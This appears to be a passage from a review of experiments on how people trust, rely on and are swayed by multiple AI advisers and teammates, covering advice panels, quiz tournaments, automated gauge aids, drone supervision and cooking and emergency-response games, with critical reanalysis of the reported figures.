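Participants were right 64% of the time on average before they saw any advice. If three independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, all disagreed with such a person, the advisers would be right in (0.343 × 0.36) / (0.343 × 0.36 + 0.027 × 0.64) = 88% of cases. The trees were right less often than this, which suggests that they often shared the same errors, and people had no way to see this from the advice.

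Unanimous advice also made people more confident. On the income task, their average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.4 out of 6 after unanimous advice from three AIs, and fell from 3.5 to 3.3 when the AIs disagreed. An adviser that repeats another's errors could therefore make people more likely to give a wrong answer and more confident in it.

Agreement also strongly affects people who know the subject well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. Each team picked two AIs from a pool of 16 systems built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation before giving a final answer.

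Teams switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right. Overall, they used the advice well, as the players' first answer was right 42.8% of the time and their final answer 81.7%. Someone who always knew which AI to believe, and copied it, would have been right only 77.6% of the time.

The quiz provides less evidence about what happens when both AIs agree on a wrong answer. Gor and colleagues write that teams then abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time, but their detailed results do not support this. They list no such errors among the 421 cases where the players were right and the AIs agreed with each other, though in many of these the AIs may have agreed with the players too. Teams abandoned correct answers in 12.9% of the 62 cases where neither AI supported the team's answer,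 but these include cases where the AIs gave two different wrong answers. The quiz therefore supports the claim that agreement between AIs leads people to correct answers, but not the claim that it often misleads experts.

### Evidence or social pressure

In the discussions of social issues, people seemed to respond to pressure. They reported more normative influence from five agents than from one, but no more informational influence. Song and colleagues argue that people may see several AI agents as one source repeating itself. That would have been sensible in their experiment, since the extra agents added no new arguments.

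The advice panels suggest that people also treat agreement as evidence. One participant who repeatedly saw several AIs disagree with them wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Average ratings of felt pressure stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6 in every group and did not rise steadily with panel size. People also switched about as often when Tsuchiya and Baba gave three AIs names, photographs and a conversational style. They might have switched more often with these human features if they were mainly trying to fit in. The switching rate was 63% with the features and 64% without them on the income task, 41% and 40% on reoffending, and 52% and 45% on dating.

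Pressure may still affect some people. One participant in the dating task wrote, "I felt I had to go along" when the panel formed a majority. In the reoffending group with five advisers, people who reported more pressure also switched more often (correlation 0.42). But this link was statistically significant in only one of the nine groups, so it could easily be a coincidence.

In an experiment by Lee and Lee, 127 people in the United Kingdom and the United States each discussed two statements with three GPT-4o agents. One statement was about a fact, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and the other was about values or preferences, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip. Participants marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the discussion and after each of its four rounds.

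Lee and Lee assigned each participant to one of three arrangements:

- **Majority:** all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- **Minority:** one agent opposed the participant and two supported them throughout.
- **Spreading dissent:** one agent opposed the participant at first, a second joined it in the third round, and the last joined in the fourth.

On questions of value, people moved about 11 points from their first opinion in all three arrangements. On questions of fact, they moved 31 points when all the agents opposed them, 24 when one did, and 18 when dissent spread. These are averages over the four rounds, calculated from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model. The pattern fits the idea that people use agreement as evidence, since agreement can help someone get a factual answer right but, on a question like tipping, mostly reveals what others prefer. All participants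 had three agents, however, so the experiment did not test whether three have more influence than one.

Some people also became surer of their own view when all the agents opposed them. Of the participants whom all three agents opposed on a question of fact, 24% moved consistently towards the agents' position, 17% became consistently surer of their own, and 59% moved in both directions. The average net movement towards the opposing side was about 12 points in this group and 13 in the group with one dissenter. More people crossed from one side of the scale to the other when all the agents opposed them (46%) than when one did (26%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

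Some participants distrusted complete agreement. One said it "looked coordinated or scripted" and wondered why no agent had raised a counterpoint. The suspicion was reasonable, since one model ran all three agents.

### What one dissenting agent does

A dissenting agent can make it easier for people to keep a correct answer. Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks had only two possible answers, so an adviser who disagreed with the majority always agreed with a person who also disagreed with it. On the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it in 21% of cases when all three advisers were wrong, and in 60% when one adviser agreed with them.

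But a dissenter also makes people less willing to accept good advice. The table shows how often people in the three-adviser groups gave up their first answer when the panel's majority was right and when it was wrong.

| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | 2–1 and right | 2–1 and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
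| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People were poor at telling correct majorities from wrong ones, with or without a dissenter. In two of the tasks, they gave in to unanimous panels slightly more often when the panel was wrong than when it was right. A dissenter reduced switching to wrong answers by 33 to 39 percentage points, but also reduced switching to correct answers by 22 to 44 points. Like Ana in the earlier example, they changed how often they followed the advice but didn't get much better at judging it.

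An AI's agreement makes people more likely to keep their answer even when it is wrong, and this happened with the quiz teams too. Across all questions, teams with a wrong first answer failed to adopt a correct one from an AI only 3.9% of the time. That rose to 64.5% when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one. The second figure comes from only 31 cases, so it is uncertain, but the difference is large.

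Tsuchiya and Baba recommend that panels show minority views so that people do not follow a consensus uncritically. This should help most when dissent signals that the majority may be wrong. With three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right in 93% of cases and a 2–1 majority in 70%, so people have good reason to be more cautious after a split. But if a designer tells one agent to object every time, its objection is no evidence that the others are wrong, and people might reject good advice about as often as they avoid bad advice.

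More disagreement can cancel the benefit of the advice. In all three tasks, participants' accuracy improved after they saw a 2–1 or 4–1 split, but not after a 3–2 split. On the income task, a 3–2 split also lowered their average confidence from 3.8 to 3.2. Tsuchiya and Baba think the confusion from 3–2 splits helps explain why five advisers did no better than three.

People's responses to a dissenting agent also depend on what it says. Participants in Lee and Lee's study described vague or repetitive objections as stubborn, but some changed their minds when the dissenter gave exact dates and definitions. Others rechecked their facts because it kept disagreeing. An objection that a person can check is useful even if they don't know how reliable the agent is.

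The presence of a dissenter coincided with higher ratings of the agents. These are the average ratings out of 7 across both kinds of question, again calculated from the statistical model:

| Arrangement of the three agents | Trust | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| All oppose the participant | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| One opposes, two support | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| One opposes at first, others join it | 4.1 | 4.7 |

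Lee and Lee describe these results as a preference for the dissenting agent. However, the middle row combines ratings of the dissenter and the two agents that supported the participant, and the dissenter's ratings were slightly, but not significantly, lower. People may simply have liked having two agents on their side. The agents that unanimously opposed people moved opinions furthest on questions of fact but received the lowest trust ratings.

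Each added agent may make a team harder to predict, but the number of agents cannot be the only thing that determines how predictable people find them. Every participant dealt with three agents, yet the predictability ratings differed by about a point depending on what the agents did, and were lowest when agents changed sides during the discussion.

### Advice and shared work

In nearly all of this evidence, the agents gave opinions and the person made the decision. People who share work with agents may never see them agree or disagree. In the kitchen game, for example, one agent chops while another carries plates, and the player relies on both without comparing their answers. Agreement is more likely to matter to a supervisor. Someone who manages a team of coding agents might see that three of them approved a fourth's change and decide not to check it. If all four run on the same model,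 three approvals may be little better evidence than one that the change is sound.

In the tossup part of the quiz tournaments, any player or AI could interrupt and answer for the team as soon as it was ready. A wrong answer prevented the whole team from trying again and could lose it points. Teams could mute an AI, but they had to do so before they knew its answer, so they could not wait to see whether the two AIs agreed.

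Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted an AI. In one game, an AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI for the rest of the game. The AI's suggestions would still appear on bonus questions, so players could stop trusting an AI to act alone but still use its advice.

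Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. But the teams made 73% of their muting decisions later than the best moment, by which time the AI may already have lost them points.

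## The case that reliability and behaviour matter more than number

On this view, people respond to what their AI teammates do and how they are presented. The number of agents matters only when it changes one of these things. A player in the kitchen who dislikes working with three agents because they keep burning the soup might dislike working with one such agent just as much. A third agent would lower trust if it made more mistakes than the other two or got in their way.

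### The same teammate under a different label

In an online experiment, Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta had 778 people work in real time with the same commercial language model, presented either as a tool or as a teammate. People trusted the model significantly more when it was presented as a teammate, and wrote to it in a more positive tone. The label did not make the model more capable, so whether the extra trust was justified depends on how reliable the model already was. People's earlier experience with AI also predicted how they saw it, so two members of one team may trust the same agent differently before it has done anything.

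People may also trust an AI less than a human who does the same job. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, tested this with 247 teams of two and 106 teams of three, recruited from a German and a Dutch university. The teams chose features for a fitness app, once for students and once for people over 65. Each member had information that the others lacked, so they had to share it by text chat to find the best options.

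Participants played every "AI" in the experiment because Georganta and Ulfert thought the AI systems of the time could not hold a natural enough conversation. The participant playing the software developer first took a short tutorial on how to write as people expect a machine to write, which included sticking to the facts and avoiding emotions. The developers in all-human teams took the same tutorial, so the two kinds of team differed mainly in what people believed about the developer.

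Georganta and Ulfert measured two kinds of trust on a scale from 1 to 5. Cognitive trust is confidence in a teammate's competence and reliability, and affective trust comes from closeness and emotional ties. These are the other members' average ratings of the developer:

| | Supposed AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, teams of two | 3.95 | 4.25 |
| Cognitive trust, teams of three | 3.93 | 3.95 |
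| Affective trust, teams of two | 3.40 | 3.51 |
| Affective trust, teams of three | 3.21 | 3.44 |

Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant. In the larger team, the third member was another human, so the experiment provides no evidence about adding a second AI. At most, it suggests that the AI label matters less when a person also has a human teammate.

Even that is uncertain. The gap in cognitive trust was 0.30 points in teams of two and 0.02 in teams of three. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the difference between these gaps has a standard error of about 0.16 points, so it could be due to chance. The gap in affective trust was larger in teams of three.

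The label also seems to have affected the participants who played the AI. In teams of two, they trusted their partner less than developers in all-human teams did (3.57 against 3.85), although they knew that the partner was human. Their partners may have written less warmly to a supposed machine, or playing a machine may have made the participants feel more distant.

Georganta and Ulfert attribute the lower trust in teams of two partly to people seeing the AI as less trustworthy in its ability, integrity and concern for the team. Their statistical model links having an AI partner to lower perceived trustworthiness (a coefficient of −0.19), which fits poorly with the near-zero simple correlation between the two (0.01). Labelling a teammate as AI made no significant difference to performance at either team size.

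In their other experiment, *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (2024), 127 people imagined being in a five-member team organising a book tour. They read a profile of a new data analyst, either an AI or a human. This time affective trust was lower for the AI, while cognitive trust was about the same. People also chose to rely on the AI and the human to a similar extent. The profile described a competent analyst, which may have settled the question of ability, whereas participants in the app experiment had to judge ability from a conversation.

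These experiments support the claim that presentation affects trust, but their results differ on which kind of trust it affects. The effects may also be too small to detect in an experiment with 12 players, such as *MindAgent*.

### When one agent fails

A person working with several agents has to decide what one agent's failure means for the others. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, explain the two possible responses using the automated systems in a car. A driver whose adaptive cruise control fails may lose trust in the cruise control alone, which is **component-specific trust**, or in the car's other automated systems as well, which is **system-wide trust**.

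Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found evidence of system-wide trust. Their 36 participants followed a moving target in a simulated drone flight while watching two gauges for signs of failure. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system rather than judge each on its own record, so the more reliable aid lost trust because the other was unreliable.

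With only two gauges, one bad aid makes up half of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes two later experiments with more gauges. In one, three perfect aids worked alongside an imperfect one. In the other, one of the eight aids was right either 100% or 70% of the time. In both, people still grouped the aids together. False alarms damaged trust in the other aids more than missed failures did.

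How much a bad aid lowers people's view of the other aids' reliability should depend on how people combine their experience of them all. The table shows how reliable a person would think a perfect aid is if one other aid is right 70% of the time and all the rest are perfect.

| Number of aids | Judges each aid separately | Averages all the aids | Judges every aid by the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
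| 4 | 100% | 93% | 70% |
| 8 | 100% | 96% | 70% |

If people judge a team by the average reliability of its agents, adding reliable agents makes up for a bad one. If they judge it by its worst agent, trust could fall as the team grows even though the agents are no less reliable. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of being right only 70% of the time, and is otherwise always right. The expected rating from a person who averages would be 97% for a team of any size. From a person who goes by the worst agent, it would be 97% with one agent, 92% with three and 88% with five.

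Keller and Rice's description of their results fits averaging, but if people only averaged, one might expect the effect to fade with eight gauges. The experiments do not settle this, because they differed in more than the number of gauges. The four-gauge experiment, for example, had no flying task and used missed failures instead of false alarms.

Rice and colleagues also looked for system-wide trust in imagined situations. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight and 120 to imagine a long drive in a rental car. About half of each group imagined a fault, either the plane's oxygen masks dropping by mistake or the car's low-fuel light coming on when the tank was almost full. The rest imagined the same trip without the fault. Everyone then rated their trust in the oxygen masks or fuel light and in four other devices, such as the plane's landing gear or the car's brakes.

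Rice and colleagues concluded that the failure lowered trust in the other devices too. Their main test supports this only weakly because it averages trust across all five devices, including the one that failed. A large drop in trust in that device alone could produce a significant result. They also found that people who felt more negative about failing automation lost more trust in the other four devices. These feelings accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust among people who imagined the failure on the plane and 18% among those who imagined it in the car.

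Losing trust in the whole group is sometimes reasonable. Suppose half of all kitchen crews run on a good model, whose agents get 95% of steps right, and half on a poor one, whose agents get 70% right. Before seeing a new crew at work, a player should expect an agent to get about 83% of steps right. If one agent then makes a mistake on its first step, the chance that the crew runs on the poor model rises from 50% to 86%, and the player should expect the other agents to get only 74% of steps right.

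Participants in the gauge experiments had less reason to generalise in this way, since they could compare each aid's advice with its own gauge. Someone working with three copies of the same language model has more reason to, because the copies probably share weaknesses. Generalising could therefore be an error with one set of agents and good judgment with another.

### Fighter pilots and a faulty aircraft

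Experienced operators may be better at telling agents apart. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues. Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots sat in a realistic cockpit simulator and supervised four uncrewed aircraft at a time. They watched each aircraft for errors, reported anything unusual, and chose one to strike a ground target.

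Each pilot flew six scenarios. One aircraft was unreliable in four of them, and all the aircraft were reliable in the other two. The faulty aircraft did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others, which suggests that trust was component-specific.

But a study of 13 people could easily miss a moderate effect, and Lyons warned that other researchers need to repeat it. The task may also have affected the result, because a pilot choosing one aircraft for a strike must compare all four, while a person watching gauges never has to make that choice. The difference from the earlier results could therefore be due to the pilots' experience, the choice they had to make, or the small sample.

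The researchers also tried to make the aircraft seem more distinct by giving them different kinds of names and suggesting they had different capabilities. This had no significant effect on trust. Lyons thought the scenarios might not have given pilots enough reason to care about the differences. Different names alone may not be enough to make people judge three AI teammates separately.

The pilots still reported a higher mental workload when dealing with an unreliable aircraft than with a reliable one. An unreliable agent can therefore make a team harder to work with even if people continue to trust its other members.

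### Reliability when people and agents share the work

Judging agents separately can help a team finish sooner. Suppose a person must divide 12 blocks between two agents that work at the same time, and each attempt to move a block takes one minute. One agent always succeeds, while the other fails half the time and has to try again. A person who trusts both equally might give them six blocks each. The reliable agent would finish in 6 minutes, but the other would need about 12. A person who had noticed the difference could give the reliable agent eight blocks and the other four, and both would finish in about 8 minutes.

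Chung et al. studied a similar task with 30 teams, each made up of two people and two agents. The people searched for blocks of a certain colour and told the agents to move them to a drop zone. The agents followed fixed rules. Each team completed 10 trials, in which the agents had one of three combinations of reliability:

- **Perfect:** both agents were 100% reliable.
- **Mixed:** one agent was 100% reliable and the other 50%.
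- **Imperfect:** both agents were 50% reliable.

After each trial, participants rated their trust in each teammate and in the team as a whole. Shorter completion times were associated with higher trust in the team and closer agreement between the two people's trust ratings. The two people in faster teams also communicated more effectively and in more similar ways.

These links do not show that trust made the teams faster, because reliable agents would both save time and earn trust, and people gave their ratings after seeing how the trial went. Agreement between the two people could still matter in its own right. If one person trusts an agent and the other does not, they may divide the work badly or send the agent conflicting instructions. A team's average trust rating would hide that disagreement.

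The participants in that experiment acted partly as supervisors, since the agents waited for their commands. Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, studied a task closer to teamwork. In a simulated chase, 104 people each worked with two AI agents to capture a moving target. A player in such a game has to anticipate where both agents are going, because the target can escape through any gap they leave.

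Rodriguez varied the agents' reliability and used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. The analysis linked reliability to the results of the chase partly through people's trust and their situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on around them). This supports the idea that agents' behaviour affects the team through how people see the agents. But Rodriguez directly varied only reliability, so something else that changed with it, such as how hard people tried, could have affected both their trust and their results.

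Rodriguez reports that lower reliability sometimes had unintended benefits, depending on the task and its surroundings. In two other experiments in the same dissertation, each with more than 500 people, explanations and control over a recommendation system could lead people to trust it too much. Making the recommendations less reliable reduced this excess trust because people used their own judgment more. Those experiments involved a single system that gave advice, so the benefit may not apply to a chase, where an agent's mistake can let the target escape before anyone has time to correct it.

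### Better teamwork from the same number of agents

Agents can also differ in how well they fit in with people's actions. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) tested three AI players in Overcooked-AI, a game in which players cook and serve onion soup. They trained two of them, MEP and GAMMA, mainly by having them practise with a wide range of simulated partners. The training for the third, IBTS, also encouraged good teamwork.

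Sheng and Paleja trained IBTS in three main steps. They first trained a varied set of simulated teams, giving agents an extra reward for actions, such as putting an onion within a teammate's reach, that made the teammate more likely to follow up with a useful step. Next, they trained a program to recognise which of these teams the current play most resembled. Finally, they rewarded the AI player for moving the play towards the patterns of the more successful teams.

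For the last step, they estimated the quality of the current play as

*Q* = *p*₁*S*₁ + *p*₂*S*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*S*ₘ

where *p* is how strongly the play resembles each of the *m* teams and *S* is that team's score, from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two teams, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4. If the play resembles both equally, its quality is 0.65. If it soon resembles the better team at 80%, its quality rises to 0.80, and the AI player receives a reward based on the gain of 0.15.

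Sheng and Paleja then recruited 30 people. Ten played with each AI player on their own, and the other 20 did so in pairs. The participants could not talk during the game. The game continued only after every player had chosen a move, so the AI could not overwhelm people with its speed the way the agents in CrafTeam had.

The AI player's behaviour made a clear difference in some kitchens. These are the average scores in the two cases where IBTS did significantly better than both of the others:

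| Team and kitchen | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person and one AI, long chain of steps | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Two people and one AI, players depend on each other for ingredients and tools | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

In the first row, changing how the AI behaved raised the score by up to 45% without adding a player. But IBTS did significantly better in only 4 of the 12 comparisons across both team sizes and all three kitchens. Comparing the scores in the two rows does not isolate the effect of adding a person, because the kitchens were different.

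After playing with each AI, the participants in pairs rated separately whether their human and AI teammates were trustworthy, whether their actions were "reliable and predictable", and whether they felt comfortable depending on them. Even IBTS received lower trust ratings than the human teammates. Sheng and Paleja conclude that better performance alone does not close the gap. The human teammates may have had an advantage, because nearly all the participants played in the same room and could see each other's gestures and expressions.

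The question about "reliable and predictable" actions combines two qualities. An agent that always blocks the same doorway is predictable but not much help, and two players who agree on this might still rate it very differently. The questionnaire's wording also refers to "AI teammates" as a group, which works only when there is just one AI teammate.

### What these experiments leave open

None of these experiments compared teams with different numbers of AI teammates. People worked with one AI in the label and cooking experiments, two in the block-moving and chase experiments, and four in the flight simulator. The results show that presentation, reliability and behaviour can matter, but not whether the number of teammates also matters.

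The gauge studies come closer because they used two, four and eight aids, but the studies also differed in other ways. In the advice panels, unanimity affected participants more than panel size did, but they were judging opinions rather than sharing work.

How the effects of number and reliability compare also depends on how much each one changes. Adding a second agent may seem minor next to raising an agent's reliability from 50% to 100%. The result could differ if researchers compared an increase from one agent to ten with a rise in reliability from 90% to 95%.

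Number and behaviour are also hard to separate. If a third agent blocks the stove, someone could blame its behaviour, but the same behaviour might have caused no trouble in a kitchen with fewer agents. If every problem that comes with a larger team counts as behaviour, no result could show that number matters. The claim is easier to test if it is limited to agents that are equally reliable and equally good at keeping out of each other's way. If the claim is right, people should give similar ratings to one, two or three of them.

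For someone deciding how many agents to use, the overall effect may matter more than its cause. If a fifth agent makes a team confusing, the manager has a problem, even when the confusion comes entirely from collisions between agents. Knowing the cause would still help the manager choose a remedy, since better coordination might fix the problem without removing an agent.

A fair test would vary number and reliability separately. Two groups could work with agents that are right 90% of the time, one group with a single agent and the other with three. Two more groups could do the same with agents that are right 70% of the time. If number has no effect of its own, ratings would differ between the two levels of reliability but not between one agent and three.

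Such a test would need roughly 110 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points in trust, if ratings vary as much as they did in Georganta and Ulfert's teams of two. It would need fewer if each person worked in both a team with one agent and a team with three, but people might then carry over what they learned in the first team to the second.

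## What changes when the number of AI teammates is varied

Few experiments have people share one task with different numbers of language-model agents and then compare their ratings with the team's success. *MindAgent*, which had 12 players, still comes closest. As the number of agents rose from one to three, success tended to rise and players depended on the agents more, but ratings of trust, predictability and helpfulness did not differ. Newer experiments have far more participants, but most measured other things, such as how safe people felt in the team or whether they agreed with its result. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, lists how trust and over-reliance affect such teams among its open questions.

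Most of these experiments also kept team size fixed, so each added agent replaced a person. In the kitchen game, adding a third agent gives the player more help without replacing anyone.

### One or two language-model teammates

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) had 905 people discuss a task by text chat for 10 minutes in teams of three that included zero, one or two AIs. Some participants ranked salvaged items by their value for survival after a crash in the snow, some debated whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or several pedestrians, and some made up a film plot. Everyone also did the task alone before and after the discussion. The researchers did not tell participants until the end that a teammate might be an AI.

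The agents were either supportive, encouraging people and looking for agreement, or contrarian, questioning ideas and arguing for alternatives. The table shows results averaged over the three tasks, in standard deviations above or below the overall average. Psychological safety is how safe people feel speaking up and taking risks in the team. Two raters who did not know which teams included AIs scored the discussions. The last column compares each person's second attempt at the task with the first.

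| Team | Psychological safety | Satisfaction | Discussion quality | Individual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| Two people, one supportive AI | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| One person, two supportive AIs | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Two people, one contrarian AI | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| One person, two contrarian AIs | −0.57 | −0.33 | −0.66 | 0.07 |
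| One person, one AI of each kind | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

The effect of a second agent on psychological safety depended on how the agents behaved. A second contrarian agent lowered it by a further 0.34. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, chance alone would seldom produce a drop that large. A second supportive agent lowered it by only 0.08, which is well within the range of chance. The gap in psychological safety between two supportive and two contrarian agents was 0.77.

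This is good evidence that the AI teammates' behaviour matters more than their number, at least for how safe people feel. The evidence that number matters too is weaker, because the second contrarian agent replaced a human teammate. The added agent may have made the discussion more hostile, or the participant may have missed having a human who could take their side.

Adding agents had no consistent effect on performance, which could be scored only on the survival task because only that task had an expert answer. People who had talked to one contrarian AI improved by 0.85 more than people in all-human teams, and people who had talked to two improved by 0.43 more. The order was reversed for supportive AIs, at 0.39 more for one and 0.62 more for two. Only the 0.85 and 0.62 differences were statistically significant. The teams did not submit a joint answer, so these figures measure how much each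 person improved when answering alone afterwards.

Participants correctly identified 31% of their AI teammates and mistook 28% of their human teammates for AIs. The ratings therefore reflect how people reacted to one or two teammates who behaved in a certain way, and whom they mostly did not recognise as AIs. Someone who knows that both teammates are AIs could respond quite differently. Yan and colleagues did not measure trust in the agents, reliance on them or their predictability.

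### Groups with a larger share of agents

In a workplace or an online community, AI agents may come to outnumber people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, using groups of 24 players. In each of 40 rounds, every player got a random partner, and both described the same abstract shape in writing. They then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured a group's success by how similar its members' descriptions ended up, with 1 meaning identical.

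| AI agents | People | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

Success rose, fell and rose again as agents replaced people. When there were three agents, they mostly adapted to the people, who described the shape as something like a sitting rabbit. When there were 18, the six remaining people moved towards the agents' style of listing triangles and squares. With 8 or 12 agents, neither side fully adopted the other's style. Comparing only two of these groups could have suggested that agents help, hurt or make little difference.

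The groups with 3 and 18 agents were about equally successful, but people agreed less with the final description in the group with 18 agents. They also tended to see the AIs as leading that group more, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

After the game, each person reviewed nine exchanges, guessed whether the partner in each was an AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's wording. In the groups with up to 12 agents, people were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI. In the group with 18 agents, they were more willing when they thought so, by 0.88 points on a five-point scale. This rating is close to a measure of reliance, but it records what people said they would do rather than what they did. The reversal is also based on answers from six people.

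Chen and colleagues then changed the agents while keeping their number at eight. With a smaller and weaker model, the final similarity was 0.725 instead of 0.534. That difference of 0.19 is nearly as large as the widest gap in the table, 0.22. The weaker model's wording was less consistent from round to round, so the people converged among themselves. When the researchers told the stronger model's agents to stick to their own descriptions, similarity fell by a further 9.6%.

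Each row of the table appears, from the published counts, to describe a single group. One group of strangers may settle on a description sooner than another for reasons unrelated to AI, so the exact shares at which success falls and recovers are uncertain.

*1, 2, or 3 in a HAT?* (Nguyen, 2020) measured trust directly, but in imagined teams. The 226 participants read about a six-member team in which agents were the majority, half or the minority, and the agent was either a leader or a subordinate. They rated their trust in the agents and their intention to work with them. Few of the results were statistically significant. With roughly 75 people for each mix, the study could reliably detect only differences of a little under half a standard deviation or more, so it does not rule out smaller ones. Because participants only read about the agents, they also had no experience of trying to predict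 what several agents would do next.

### Two agents or none

In *TeamBench* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues asked about trust in language-model teammates and also scored the work. They divided software and data tasks into three roles. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor changes the files, and a verifier decides whether the result is good enough. The computer system stops each from doing the others' work.

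Eighteen people completed 40 sessions. They worked alone with full access, as the verifier for an AI planner and an AI executor, or in a team of three people with one role each. A program later scored their work.

| | One person alone | One person, two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Trust in the AI planner, out of 5 | – | 3.71 | – |
| Trust in the AI executor, out of 5 | – | 3.71 | – |
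| Usefulness of the AI planner, out of 5 | – | 3.76 | – |
| Quality of the AI executor, out of 5 | – | 3.59 | – |
| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Average share of checks passed | 80% | 79% | 60% |
| Sessions in which the verifier approved the work | – | 16 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| Sessions that passed every check | 1 of 12 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 11 |

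People with two agents passed about as many checks as people working alone, in roughly a quarter of the time. The agents may not account for all of this difference, because participants chose their own tasks and how to work on them, and those who chose to work with agents may have picked easier tasks. The three-person teams mostly had hard tasks, which could explain their low average.

People also relied heavily on the agents. They approved the agents' work in 16 of the 17 sessions with agents, although only four of the results passed every check. The true number of faultless results may be higher, because Kim and colleagues could not fully recreate one of the software tests when they rescored the work. People without AI teammates approved faulty work too, since the human verifiers in the three-person teams approved everything their colleagues produced.

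Only ten people took part in the 17 sessions with agents. Nine of those sessions lasted less than three minutes, and some participants may have clicked through without trying. In a larger study, the researchers plan to exclude sessions with agents that last less than five minutes. More importantly, nobody worked with just one agent, so the trust ratings, which describe a team with two agents, cannot show whether adding the second agent raised or lowered trust.

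### Agents that could not talk

The clearest comparison of one AI teammate with two comes from an older experiment, whose agents were not language models. In *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021), McNeese, Schelble and colleagues recruited 60 people online to play NeoCITIES, a simulation of a city's emergency services. One player runs the police, one the fire service and one the hazardous-materials service. A tanker collision, for example, needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. Teams score more by sending the right vehicles quickly, and lose points if they don't resolve an emergency in time.

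The agents had learned the game by reinforcement learning, trying actions and keeping those that earned rewards. One model learned all three roles over 200,000 practice rounds. It sent vehicles promptly and methodically but could not use the team's chat. Participants knew in advance which of their teammates were AIs.

Ten teams of each kind played five rounds of five minutes. People then rated *team cognition*, or how much the members shared an understanding of the task and of each other. McNeese and colleagues published the scores only in a chart, so the table uses scores worked out from the gaps they describe in words, with the all-AI teams set at 100.

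| Team | Approximate score | Perceived team cognition, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 40 | 74.82 |
| Two people, one AI | 83 | 43.78 |
| One person, two AIs | 83 | 43.00 |
| Three AIs | 100 | – |

The first AI doubled the team's score and cut perceived team cognition by 31 points. The second AI changed almost nothing. Scores in the two kinds of mixed team differed by 0.32%, and the ratings by less than one point. (The paper's abstract puts the mixed teams 58% below the all-human teams, but the ratings are about 42% lower. The mixed teams' ratings were about 58% *of* the others.)

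Adding the second agent did not lower the ratings again, as would be expected if each added agent made a team noticeably harder to understand. This may be because both agents ran on the same model and followed the same methodical routine. A player who had worked out how the hazardous-materials agent behaved could expect much the same from the fire agent. This supports the objection that people do not need a separate mental model of every agent.

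But the ratings for the two mixed teams come from only 20 and 10 people, so the study could have missed a real difference of several points. Team cognition is also broader than predictability or trust. The questionnaire asks about "an atmosphere of trust", but also about whether teammates listen well and whether they try to express their opinions. An agent that cannot chat is bound to score badly on the last two, so the questionnaire's design probably explains some of the drop. By the same reasoning, ratings should have fallen further when adding the second AI left the player with nobody to talk to, but they didn't, and it is not clear why.

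Other research also suggests that the first AI has a large effect on how a team works. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, concludes that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, a supportive AI that people took for a human did not cause these declines, so they may come from knowing that a teammate is an AI, or from working with one that cannot talk.

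Labeling a teammate as an AI may be enough to hurt a team's performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), 22 teams scored points by steering through rings. Teams that believed they had an AI teammate scored lower than all-human teams, even though a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI. A lack of skill is unlikely to explain the lower scores, but the expert may have played less naturally to pass for a machine.

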